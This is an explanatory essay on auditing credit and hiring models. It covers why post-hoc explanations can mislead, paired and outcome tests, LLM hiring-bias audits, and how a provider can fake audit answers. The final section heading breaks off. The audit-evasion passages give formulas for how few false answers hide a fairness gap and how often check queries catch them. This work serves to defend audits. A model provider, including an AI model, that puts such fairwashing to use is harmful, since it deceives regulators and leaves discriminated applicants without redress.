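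### Checking the explanation or testing the model

An auditor who can run the model can discover more quickly that it depends on sex by changing the sex of some applicants and seeing whether the decisions change. Le Merrer and Trédan's search for incoherent pairs already works like this, since it compares only decisions and would work the same without any explanations. Checking any explanation takes queries, which the auditor could instead use to test the model directly.

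In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) compare how many queries an auditor needs to check explanations from Anchors and to test pairs of applicants directly. By the formula they use, about 18,400 queries are enough to estimate one explanation's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence. If changing an applicant's sex alters the decision in 1 percent of cases, 299 random pairs that differ only in sex (598 queries) are enough to find an example with the same confidence. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who has good reason to suspect lies to ignore these explanations and test pairs.

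The same paper also contains the best reply to the redundancy argument: an auditor can learn far more from an honest explanation than from a decision. For a linear model, one counterfactual shows whether a given input matters. The bank from the first example scores applicants as 30 + 2 × income − 3 × debt + 5 × years at current address, with money in thousands, and lends at 100 points. The refused applicant scores 70. Measured in a straight line, the closest applicant who would get the loan earns £1,580 more, owes £2,370 less and has lived at her address 3.95 years longer. These changes are in the ratio 2 to −3 to 5, the same as the weights. The auditor therefore learns from a single query that years at the address affect the score, because the counterfactual would leave them unchanged if their weight were zero. Without explanations, the number of queries needed to learn a linear model grows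 with the number of inputs.

The benefit depends on the type of explanation and model. Anchors may not help in the worst case, but typical ones more than halved the number of queries needed on one census dataset. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path of questions that led to each decision as the explanation. On credit-card default data, their auditor needed an average of 54 queries to discover that a large tree used sex, compared with 905 for random testing. On forest-cover data, it needed an average of 2 queries for the largest tree, compared with 9 for random testing.

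All these savings depend on an honest provider. *XAudit* assumes that the decisions and explanations are truthful, that the auditor knows the type of model, and that both sides have agreed on the explanation method. The single-query result also requires the explanation to give the exact closest counterfactual, measured by straight-line distance. With the scaled distance that Wachter and colleagues suggest, the closest counterfactual for this applicant changes only her income, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that address didn't matter.

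Cryptography could reduce the need to trust the provider. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a way for a provider to prove that it computed an explanation correctly on a particular model without revealing the model. That would prevent the provider from explaining a substitute model instead. But the provider could still train a biased model whose correctly computed explanations look innocuous.

If the provider may be lying, the advantage can disappear even in the linear example. Suppose the bank wants to hide the role of the address, so it tells the auditor that the closest successful applicant earns £4,620 more and owes £6,930 less. Such a person would get the loan, so the auditor can confirm that part of the claim. To show that someone closer would also get it, she can query random points nearer to the applicant than the one the bank named, as Yadav and colleagues propose. About one in nine would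 be approved, and the first approval would expose the lie. But she could also change the applicant's time at the address from two years to eight, which would turn the refusal into an approval and answer her original question with one query. Even then, she relies on the bank to answer that query with its real model. A provider can falsify such answers too, as *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes for audits of demographic parity.

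## Does it help to fix the explanation method or to require simpler models?

Suppose a rule specifies the explanation method, its settings, the reference dataset and the random seed (the number that determines a program's random draws), and the regulator runs the program herself on a copy of the bank's model. The bank can then no longer switch methods, rerun a calculation until it likes the result or compare an applicant only with her neighbours, so the only one of its four choices left is which model to use.

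Fixing the seed gives everyone the same number, but not necessarily an accurate one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, matches the exact values only with infinitely many samples. For decision trees, the rule could require TreeSHAP, which has no such sampling error. If the bank knows the seed and the reference cases in advance, it can compute the official explanation for every model it is considering and deploy the model whose explanation it likes best. The regulator can draw both after the bank hands over its model, which at least stops the bank from picking a model whose explanation looks good only with that seed and those cases.

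### What the provider can still do with the model

The lender in the earlier example gives 20 points to people in a favoured district. Suppose everyone in that district, and nobody else, uses the lender's main branch. The lender can then replace one input with the other:

score = 0.5 × income (in £000) + 20 × main branch

The decisions stay the same, but when the regulator runs SHAP with all customers as the reference, SHAP now assigns the refused applicant's branch the −16 it previously assigned to her district. The district gets zero because the model no longer includes it.

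Inputs rarely overlap completely, but partial overlap can be enough for accurate models to have different top inputs. Sharma and colleagues in effect tested fixing the explanation method, because they used the same SHAP program and sample sizes for every model in their first search. They still found accurate models with different top inputs on many datasets, though not all. On heart disease data, several models that were more accurate than the baseline reversed the apparent effect of a patient's height.

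Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, measured how much choice automated model-building software leaves its users. They ran two programs, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets and kept every model whose performance came within a set tolerance of the best. Their measure of exposure is

exposure = 1 − largest share of near-best models that agree on one important input

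An input counts as important if it ranks among a model's top few. At an exposure of 0.6, even the input that the most models agree on is important in only 40 percent of them. H2O's models disagreed more than AutoGluon's in both their predictions and their important inputs, so a provider that uses H2O has more explanations to choose from. Some of this difference may come from the measurement, because the researchers calculated importance differently for H2O's neural networks.

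An exposure of zero does not rule out manipulation, although Woźnica and colleagues think it does. If income is important in all 20 of a lender's near-best models and the district in only 12, the exposure is zero. The lender can still deploy one of the eight models in which the district is not important.

Retraining the same kind of model may also change the explanation. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, which overlap heavily. They argue that SHAP can rank each one first about half the time, depending on the training seed. They report unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models, which they say reduces reversals to below 1 percent. But the average describes a set of models that the bank might have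 used, not the one that refused the applicant. A regulator could prescribe the training seed as well, but the bank would still choose the type of model and its inputs.

Even with more access, the regulator would lack a firm basis for objecting to that choice. Bordt and colleagues consider an examiner who has the source code and the training data. She can check that the provider ran the explanation method properly and retrain the model with other settings. But if the provider's design performs well on its own data, she will struggle to show that it was inappropriate.

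### Whether an accurate attribution answers the question

Even if the bank is honest and the calculation is exact, an auditor who uses SHAP to find out whether a slightly higher income would have raised the applicant's score may do no better than guessing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output over the reference dataset. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution its function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the case in question.

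A model with one input is enough to show the problem. Say the applicant earns £30,000, half the people in the reference dataset earn £20,000, and the other half earn £40,000. The table gives two models' scores at these incomes, and each model's scores follow straight lines between them.

| Income (£000) | 20 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, model A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 90 |
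| Score, model B | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

Both models give the applicant 50 points, and both average 60 over the reference dataset. Completeness therefore requires the same attribution for both, 50 − 60 = −10. But an extra £2,000 of income would raise her score by 10 points under model A and lower it by 10 under model B. The auditor can't tell from the −10 whether the model is A or B.

Bilodeau and colleagues show how to construct such a pair for any two ways in which a model might behave near the applicant. They express the consequence as a limit on any test that relies on the attribution alone:

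specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If an auditor is testing whether the score falls as income rises, sensitivity is her chance of being right when the score does fall, and specificity is her chance of being right when it rises. Each is calculated for the model that makes that chance lowest. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, and no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

The theorem assumes, first, that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the reference cases lie outside the range the auditor is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values, but this excludes yes-or-no attributes such as foreign birth. Second, it assumes the provider could have used a model that behaves in any way near the applicant and is made of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized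 neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't. With a linear model, the auditor can recover the input's weight by dividing its attribution by the applicant's distance from the reference average, unless that distance is zero.

The theorem is about the worst case, and real models may be better behaved, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, including one on credit approval. They changed one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the direction and size of the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but a user couldn't have known in advance which data.

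They recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. For a model whose output changes at most L times as fast as its input, they give the chance of detecting an effect with n evaluations as

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in output that matters and δ is the range of inputs the auditor tests. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, an auditor who runs five evaluations has a 92 percent chance of detecting the effect of a single input. Testing ten inputs jointly takes about 20,000 evaluations.

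A later paper, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), extends the criticism to other kinds of explanation. It starts with all the models that could have produced a decision and rules out those that don't fit the explanation. The explanation is informative only if the remaining models are, as a set, less able to fit random data. By this standard, SHAP and Anchors are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general. Suppose a score stays within a hundredth of a point of a straight line but has tiny, steep ripples. Its slope at one applicant depends on the ripple and gives no information about the line.

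A correct counterfactual proves that the bank's model would approve a particular profile. This barely narrows the list of possible models, so it doesn't count as informative, but it may be what the applicant wants to know. Günther and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody can deduce anything tangible from current explanations unless the provider vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability.

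### Faults that nobody suspects

An auditor might also use explanations to find problems she hadn't thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image models they had trained to rely on an irrelevant signal. In one case, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, and the model learned to recognise the tag. In others, the signal was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

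They tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps of the important pixels, scores for concepts that the user names, and lists of the most influential training images. Heat maps and concept scores could reveal the tag or the stripes to someone who already suspected them and tested images that contained them, but were much less useful for detecting the blur. When the user didn't already suspect a specific flaw, none of the methods reliably exposed a faulty model, and the heat maps often highlighted the tag in models that didn't rely on it.

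The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who had received no warning gave a faulty model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the model. People shown lists of training images also gave a sound model a median of 3. Among people who had been told what to look for, only those shown concept scores rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2.

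*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare explanation methods on this task and argues that some may work. Adebayo and colleagues' results also apply only to images. A loan model has a list of named inputs, so an auditor can test each one even if she suspects nothing. But she could easily overlook a proxy, because the name "main branch" wouldn't make her think of the district.

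### Models that people can read

Günther and colleagues find that explanations become informative for linear functions and shallow decision trees. But people can read such models without an explanation, which suggests requiring the models themselves. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to post-hoc explanations because they can be "misleading and often wrong", a phrase Günther and colleagues quote. A readable model avoids this risk because it needs no separate explanation that could misrepresent it. Once the bank has published its formula, its choice of reference dataset or counterfactual no longer matters.

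Simple models lost little accuracy in two experiments by Bordt and colleagues, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to requiring them. Linear regression performed comparably to a random forest on the diabetes data, and the two had similarly low errors on the breast-cancer data. But a loss of even two percentage points would mean 2,000 more errors in 100,000 predictions, and we can learn little from these small datasets about larger ones, let alone about images or text. A regulator could ask for the loss to be measured for each provider's model, but someone other than the provider should train the simple model, because a provider that wants to keep its complex model has no reason to try hard with the simple one.

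A readable formula also doesn't explain its inputs. The lender's new score has two terms that anyone can understand, but it still favours the district, and a reader wouldn't discover this without knowing where the main branch's customers live. An input could even be the output of another model, such as a "stability score" from an outside company, in which case a reader could follow the formula and still not understand the decision.

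Choosing among equally good models may be even easier when the models have to be short. Lasso, a common way to build short linear models, sets many weights to exactly zero. Caraker and colleagues conclude that it can give all the importance to one of two overlapping inputs and none to the other. The lender could publish a formula that includes the branch and say truthfully that the software had dropped the district.

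The choice between models affects decisions as well as explanations. The two diabetes models made different predictions for 6 percent of patients. Woźnica and colleagues measure such disagreement with ambiguity, the share of people for whom at least one near-best model contradicts the chosen one. A regulator could require providers to report it, but providers would have to keep the models they rejected. If a bank turns down a loan applicant whom another near-best model would have approved, the published formula shows how the bank reached its decision but not why it chose that formula over the other.

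In 2022, Bordt and colleagues knew of no research on readable models in adversarial contexts. They expected such models to be harder to manipulate, but said that researchers still had to establish this. Sharma and colleagues cite 2019 work on a related trick, approximating a complex, biased model with a readable one that looks fair. Publishing a readable model therefore helps only if the provider uses it to make the decisions, and nobody can check that by reading the model.

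### What a prescribed method can establish

SHAP can still prove that a model uses an input somewhere, although not necessarily near this applicant. If the model ignores an input completely, exact SHAP gives that input zero, provided the method fills in unknown inputs without regard to the known ones. Any other value therefore proves that the model uses the input. The rule has to specify this version because another version fills in unknown inputs from people who resemble the applicant, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite findings that it can give large attributions to irrelevant inputs. If the calculation uses sampling, the value also has to be clearly larger than the sampling error. A value of zero does not prove that the model ignores the input, as the comparison with the neighbours showed.

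Neither result would connect the branch to the district. To find that connection, an auditor could apply the method from *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) to the lender's past decisions. It measures how much each attribute helps to predict a system's decisions when other attributes are randomly hidden. The method needs no access to the model, and the attributes don't have to be among the model's inputs. An auditor could therefore add each applicant's district to the records, and the district should predict refusals even though the formula uses only the branch. Rawal and colleagues warn against the common alternative of training an imitation of the model and explaining the imitation, because a provider can contest the result by pointing to another imitation with different explanations.

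The method measures whether a feature is associated with the lender's decisions, not whether the lender uses it. If people outside the favoured district also earn less, the district will help to predict refusals even if the lender considers only income.

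## What can an auditor measure instead of relying on explanations?

An auditor who can query the lender's model can separate the effects of district and income by submitting two applications with the same income but different districts. This paired test doesn't depend on the lender's explanations.

### Paired tests

Paired tests are older than AI. Le Merrer and Trédan describe how associations test a club's bouncer for discrimination by sending people to the door who differ only in a trait such as skin colour. To test hiring, researchers send employers invented applications under different names and count the replies.

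Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, tested whether 108 of the largest US companies treated job applicants differently by race. They sent most of the sampled jobs four pairs of applications, randomly giving one applicant in each pair a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Other details, such as work history, also varied at random, so their effects averaged out over the 83,643 applications. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

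The researchers aimed to send each company 1,000 applications so they could also study companies separately. They identified 23 that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that should have included no more than about one company that didn't discriminate. These companies accounted for nearly 40 percent of the contacts that Black applicants lost. But Kline and colleagues point out that such a study can miss bias that appears only at later stages, such as interviews, or only among applicants with other qualifications.

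An auditor can run the same test on a model in hours. Suppose she submits 1,000 pairs of applicants who differ only in whether their name suggests group A or group B. The model treats both applicants alike in 910 pairs, approves only the one from group A in 60, and approves only the one from group B in 30. The gap in approval rates is 30 in 1,000, or three percentage points. To find out whether chance could explain it, she can use McNemar's test, which needs only the 90 pairs with different decisions. If neither group had an advantage, these should split about evenly. The test statistic is

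(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, and a value of 10 or more about 0.16 percent of the time. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the model favours group A.

If the 90 pairs had split 45 to 45, McNemar's statistic would be zero, even though the name had changed 90 decisions, because the test measures whether one group does better overall. To show only that the name can matter, an auditor needs just one pair with different decisions, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same input. A single pair proves very little about human employers, who may have filled the job before the second application arrived.

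Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this design to 14 language models. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they invented four pairs of candidates who differed only in name. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no for each candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose only the candidate with the white name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, although two of these results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. A single model from 2023 is weak evidence of a general trend, but auditors can't assume that one model's results apply to its successor.

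A gap near zero can be misleading because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the same data, GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, chose only the white name in 871 pairs and only the Black name in 904, which is not a significant difference. Yet its decision changed with the name in 7.4 percent of pairs, compared with 5.8 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of these changes may be random, because a language model's output can vary slightly even at the setting meant to prevent it. Others may be reactions to particular names rather than to race.

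Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction. Gao and colleagues found that one of these models, Qwen3.5-397B, favoured Black names by about one point. The two results may be compatible, because Vohra and Ravikiran averaged over five models, and a one-point gap in one of them would add only 0.2 points to the average.

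Vohra and Ravikiran's audit also shows how much a test's design can affect its results. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect the researchers measured in the rankings. In another part of the study, the models seemed to treat Black and white names differently, but the two groups of names were on different applications, and the effect disappeared once the applications matched. To check whether their method could detect bias, the researchers added differences of known size to the data. The method recovered large differences well but was unreliable for ones as small as those in dispute.

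The choice of cue can also affect an audit's result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about the size and even the direction of bias. An auditor who tests only names should therefore draw conclusions only about how the model responds to names.

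A provider may also recognise a paired test and answer it differently from real applications.

### Proxies, and whether race can change by itself

A paired test can miss a proxy. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". If an auditor takes a résumé that mentions a women's football team and changes only the first name from Emma to James, both versions receive the same penalty and she finds no difference. Deleting names may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence that the prose of anonymised résumés can reveal an applicant's identity group. The lender that replaced the district with the main branch in its formula would also pass every test that changed only the district.

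Some philosophers and legal scholars raise a more basic objection, that changing a person's race and nothing else makes no sense. As Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, showing that race caused a decision seems to require changing race while holding everything else fixed. But if race is a social construct, it consists partly of names, schooling and work history. Suppose an auditor changes an applicant from Black to white but keeps his first name, Jamal, and his degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution. Those details now mean something different. If she changes them too, she has changed more than one attribute.

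A common reply is that audits change how an employer perceives race, and that this perception can vary independently. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) interprets experiments with names this way. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) rejects the reply as a convenient assumption that makes race fit the causal model.

Mossé and colleagues aren't satisfied with it either, and compare race to colour. A bird trained to peck at red objects will peck at a crimson one because it is red. A red object always has some particular shade, but its being red still causes the bird to peck. Similarly, race can cause a decision even though it changes only when some of the details that constitute it change. The auditor has to list those details, and anyone who disagrees can challenge the list.

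This reply is useful in practice because it replaces a dispute about metaphysics with a choice between tests. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) suggests that, at a minimum, attributes linked to race may have to change along with it. An auditor could run one test that changes only the name and another that changes the name, the university and the clubs. If only the second affects the decisions, the employer may answer that a degree is a legitimate qualification. Neither test can settle whether that answer is good enough, which is a legal and moral question. But the objection doesn't undermine the narrower finding that the same application would have succeeded under another name.

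### Randomising inputs and retraining the model

An auditor can also change an input for everyone at once and see what happens to the group. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, illustrate this with a moving company whose model considers gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. The model approves 20 percent of the women. An analyst replaces each woman's gender with a random value, and the approval rate stays the same. When he randomises lifting ability instead, the model approves more women. So lifting ability, not gender, is holding the women back, even though the two are correlated. The general formula is

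influence of an input = result with the real data − result after randomising that input

The result can be one person's decision, a group's approval rate or the gap between two groups' rates. When it is the gap, the method can find proxies. For example, a lender might give half a point for each £1,000 of income and 20 points for using the main branch, and lend at 30 points. All applicants earn between £20,000 and £59,000, and only those from the favoured district use the main branch. Everyone from that district gets a loan and nobody else does, a gap of 100 percentage points. The auditor then gives each applicant a branch drawn at random from those of all applicants, 80 percent of whom use the main one. About 80 percent of each group gets a loan, and the gap disappears. If she randomises income instead, the gap stays at 100 points, so the branch causes all of it. She has to know each applicant's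 district, but it doesn't have to be an input to the model.

Randomising one input at a time can miss the influence of inputs that work together. If a model approves only people who are both old and rich, changing only the age or only the income of someone young and poor doesn't change the decision. Datta and colleagues found that, for more than half of the 19,537 people in a census dataset, no single input had any influence on the model's decision. They therefore randomise sets of inputs and divide the combined effect among the inputs using the same game-theory rule as SHAP.

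When an auditor randomises a model's inputs, the arithmetic can be much the same as in an attribution reported by the provider, but the result is the auditor's own measurement. It can describe the gap between two groups as well as a single refusal. As with LIME and SHAP, though, randomising inputs can produce unrealistic applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years' work experience, and the model may treat them differently from real ones.

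An auditor can also remove an input and retrain the model. This requires the training data and code, and the result is easy to misread. Suppose the lender's data include both the branch and the district, but its model uses only the branch. If the auditor removes the branch, the retrained model can use the district instead and make the same decisions. She might then wrongly conclude that the branch had no influence on the original model. Friedler (2023) distinguishes between direct and indirect influence. The auditor measures direct influence by replacing an input with noise, and indirect influence by removing the input along with any information about it in other inputs. In each case, she checks how much worse the model performs.

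Retraining is most useful when the provider claims that it needs an input. If the lender retrains its model without the branch and the district, and the new model predicts repayment just as well while the gap shrinks, that claim is hard to sustain. This can matter legally because US discrimination law may allow a defence of business necessity, as Datta and colleagues note in discussing the moving company.

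### Comparing approval rates and later outcomes

An auditor who has only records of real decisions can still compare groups. In the earlier example, a bank approved 120 of 200 applicants from group A and 42 of 100 from group B, a gap of 18 percentage points. These are small numbers, so she should report the gap with a 95 percent confidence interval:

18 ± 1.96 × √(60 × 40 / 200 + 42 × 58 / 100) = 18 ± 11.8

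The interval runs from about 6 to 30 points. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, it would run from about 14 to 22. Chance is an unlikely explanation in both cases, but the bank can still reply that applicants from group B had more debt. The auditor could compare only applicants with similar finances, but Gaebler and Goel (2025) warn in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* that this comparison may mislead her if she leaves out a relevant factor.

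The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which looks at what happens after a decision. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) summarises his argument. If a lender holds everyone to the same standard, minority borrowers should repay as often as white borrowers, even if minority applicants are less creditworthy on average. If minority borrowers repay more often, the lender has probably accepted only exceptionally good minority applicants.

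The weakness of using repayment rates to judge a lender's standard is that the standard determines who only just qualifies for a loan, whereas the repayment rate is an average over everyone who got one. Suppose a lender accepts every applicant who is at least 80 percent likely to repay, regardless of group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants 95% likely to repay (accepted) | 150 | 50 |
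| Applicants 85% likely to repay (accepted) | 50 | 150 |
| Applicants 60% likely to repay (refused) | 50 | 200 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% |
| Expected repayment rate of borrowers | 92.5% | 87.5% |

The lender applies the same threshold to both groups, but borrowers from group A repay more often because that group has more very safe applicants. The outcome test therefore wrongly suggests that the lender demands more of group A. Researchers call this problem inframarginality.

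The test can even identify the wrong group as the victim of discrimination. In an example by Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71 percent of the red drivers they stop and 64 percent of the blue drivers. They find contraband in 39 percent of their searches of red drivers and 44 percent of their searches of blue drivers. The test indicates discrimination against red drivers, and this is correct if the police search red drivers who are at least 30 percent likely to carry contraband and blue drivers who are at least 35 percent likely. But if the risks are distributed differently, thresholds of 30 percent for red drivers and 25 percent for blue drivers produce the same four rates, even though they discriminate against blue drivers.

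Simoiu and colleagues therefore developed a threshold test, which estimates the thresholds themselves. They assume that the risks in each group follow a particular family of curves, then look for curves and thresholds that together reproduce the observed search and success rates. Because many combinations of curves and thresholds could produce a single police department's rates, they analysed 4.5 million traffic stops by 100 departments in North Carolina and assumed that race and department each shift the curves in a consistent way. They found that inframarginality made the ordinary outcome test misleading in practice. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) describes the threshold test as a hybrid because it uses both search rates and success rates.

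Gaebler and Goel object that the results are sensitive to the assumed curves, which the data alone can't determine. A lender with one national model would also be harder to assess because it has no separate departments to compare, though regional data might work instead.

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler solution, the robust outcome test. The auditor infers discrimination against a group only if the lender approves that group's members less often and the approved members repay more often. In the table above, group A has the higher repayment rate but also the higher approval rate, so the test is inconclusive. Gaebler and Goel prove that any discrimination the test finds is real, provided that one group's share of applicants rises or falls steadily as the chance of repayment increases. This condition held approximately in their data on lending, bail, police searches and law-school admissions.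 In 2.8 million California police stops, the standard outcome test suggested discrimination against white people in a third of the large agencies, while the robust test found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people.

The robust test would still fail in the example of the red and blue drivers if blue drivers were the victims, because their risks are much more spread out, so the condition doesn't hold. Gaebler and Goel suggest that such a failure may itself be a reason for suspicion. A lender that ignores useful information about one group's finances, as in redlining, will find it harder to tell that group's good applicants from its bad ones.

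For all these outcome tests, the auditor must wait until borrowers have had time to repay, and she can't use the tests if a group has no borrowers. The lender with the main branch refused everyone outside the favoured district, so the auditor would have no repayments from that group to compare.

### Which test supports which claim

| Test | Claim it can support | Data the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
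| Paired test | Changing this attribute or cue changes decisions, or one group does better overall | Matched applications and the model's or employer's decisions on them |
| Randomising an input | The model uses this input, which causes a certain part of the gap | Realistic applicant data, group membership and the ability to query the model |
| Retraining without an input | The provider can predict as well without this information | Training data and code, and data for testing accuracy |
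| Comparison of approval rates | The groups have different approval rates | Decisions and group membership for all applicants |
| Outcome test | The provider holds one group to a higher standard, if the groups' risks have similar distributions | Group membership and later outcomes of everyone approved |
| Threshold test | The provider holds one group to a higher standard, if the assumed risk curves are right | Decisions, group membership and outcomes, from many departments or regions |
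| Robust outcome test | The provider holds one group to a higher standard, if the groups' shares change steadily with risk | Decisions and group membership for all applicants, and outcomes of those approved |

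## How much can a provider hide from an auditor who can only query the model?

When an auditor submits invented applicants to a bank's model, she gets her answers from the bank. Those answers are evidence about real refusals only if the same model produces the answers and the refusals. The bank can violate this condition by falsifying its answers during the audit, or by answering truthfully with one model and later using another for real applicants.

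### False answers during the audit

Suppose a regulator tolerates a demographic parity gap of five percentage points. The bank from an earlier example approves 120 of 200 applicants from group A and 42 of 100 from group B, a gap of 18 points. If the auditor queries the model on these 300 applicants, the bank must hide 13 points of the gap to pass. It can report 13 of group B's refusals as approvals, which raises that group's reported approval rate from 42 to 55 percent. Lowering group A's reported rate by 13 points instead would take 26 false answers, because each person in the larger group accounts for half a point.

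In general, one false answer changes one group's approval rate by 1 divided by the size of that group, so lies about the smaller group have the most effect. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* derives from this the minimum number of lies that a provider needs:

false answers needed = (true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group in the audit set

The result is rounded up to a whole number. With 400 queries divided equally between two groups, hiding one percentage point takes two false answers and hiding ten points takes 20. The bank has to know which group each applicant belongs to, but it can often infer this from the rest of the application.

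The auditor can try to catch the bank by including people whose real decisions she already knows, for instance because they showed her their letters. If the bank lies about one of them, she has proof. The chance of this is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m / n)ᵏ

Here n is the number of queries, m the number of false answers, k the number of check queries, and q the chance that the bank fails to recognise a check query. If the bank recognises one, it will answer truthfully. With 20 unrecognisable checks among the 400 queries (q = 1), the auditor has about a 10 percent chance of detecting at least one false answer when there are two, and a 64 percent chance when there are 20. If the bank recognises half the checks, the 64 percent chance falls to 40 percent.

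More checks help, but the auditor may need many of them. If 20 of the bank's 400 answers are false, she has to know the real decisions for about 55 people to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false answer. If only two are false, she has to know about 310, which is so many that she has little need for the bank's answers.

The same paper calculates how many false answers would hide half of the existing gap in several datasets. The detection rates in the table are for 50 check queries, each with an 80 percent chance of going unrecognised.

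| Dataset and attribute | Gap to hide (points) | Queries | False answers | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, race | 8.2 | 1,389 | 39 | 68% |
| Reoffending, gender | 7.4 | 1,389 | 20 | 44% |
| Credit-card default, gender | 1.4 | 6,750 | 38 | 20% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.4 | 18,225 | 7 | 1.5% |

These figures come from the formulas, not from attempts to deceive a real auditor. They suggest that the lies hardest to catch also hide the least, but a small lie can be enough to make a bank that is only just over the limit appear to comply.

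The gaps for race and gender in the reoffending data are similar, but hiding the gender gap takes only half as many lies because the smaller gender group has 264 people, compared with 473 in the smaller racial group. An auditor can partly make up for such an imbalance by choosing whom to check. Suppose 40 of the 400 applicants belong to the smaller group and the bank wants to hide ten points of the gap. It needs four false answers about that group, and 20 random checks will catch it only 18 percent of the time. If the auditor checks ten people from each group, her chance rises to about 65 percent, because the four lies affect a tenth of the smaller group. The bank gains nothing by lying about the larger group instead, since it would need 36 false answers among 360 people, which is also a tenth.

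### Why more queries don't expose the lie

An auditor who relies only on the provider's answers, without check queries or some other independent source, can't detect any manipulation that makes those answers satisfy the fairness rule. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove this in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*.

A second bank might really approve 120 of the 200 applicants from group A and 55 of the 100 from group B, and its honest answers could be identical to the first bank's false ones, person by person. No statistical test can distinguish two identical sets of answers. If the auditor submits ten times as many applicants, she gets a more precise estimate of the gap in the answers, but the first bank can adjust the additional answers too.

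The bank could cheat by editing individual answers or by training a separate, fairer model for the audit. The method makes no difference, because the auditor sees only approvals and refusals either way. The proof assumes that the bank knows which queries belong to the audit and what the auditor will calculate. Both assumptions are realistic if the regulator makes the bank set up a special interface for auditors, because every query sent there is part of an audit.

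An auditor might still catch a careless bank that answers the same query differently on two occasions, or that claims to use a linear model and then sends answers no linear model could produce. But a careful bank can avoid both mistakes by storing its answers and training a fair linear model to show the auditor.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite a case from the 2024 European Parliament elections, when researchers found that data from TikTok's official interface differed significantly from what its public interface showed. Technical errors can cause such differences, so they don't prove deception, but the official data alone would have raised no suspicion. An auditor therefore needs a record of real decisions that the provider can't alter, or a technique that limits the provider's ability to cheat, such as hidden queries or cryptographic proofs.

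### A different model after the audit

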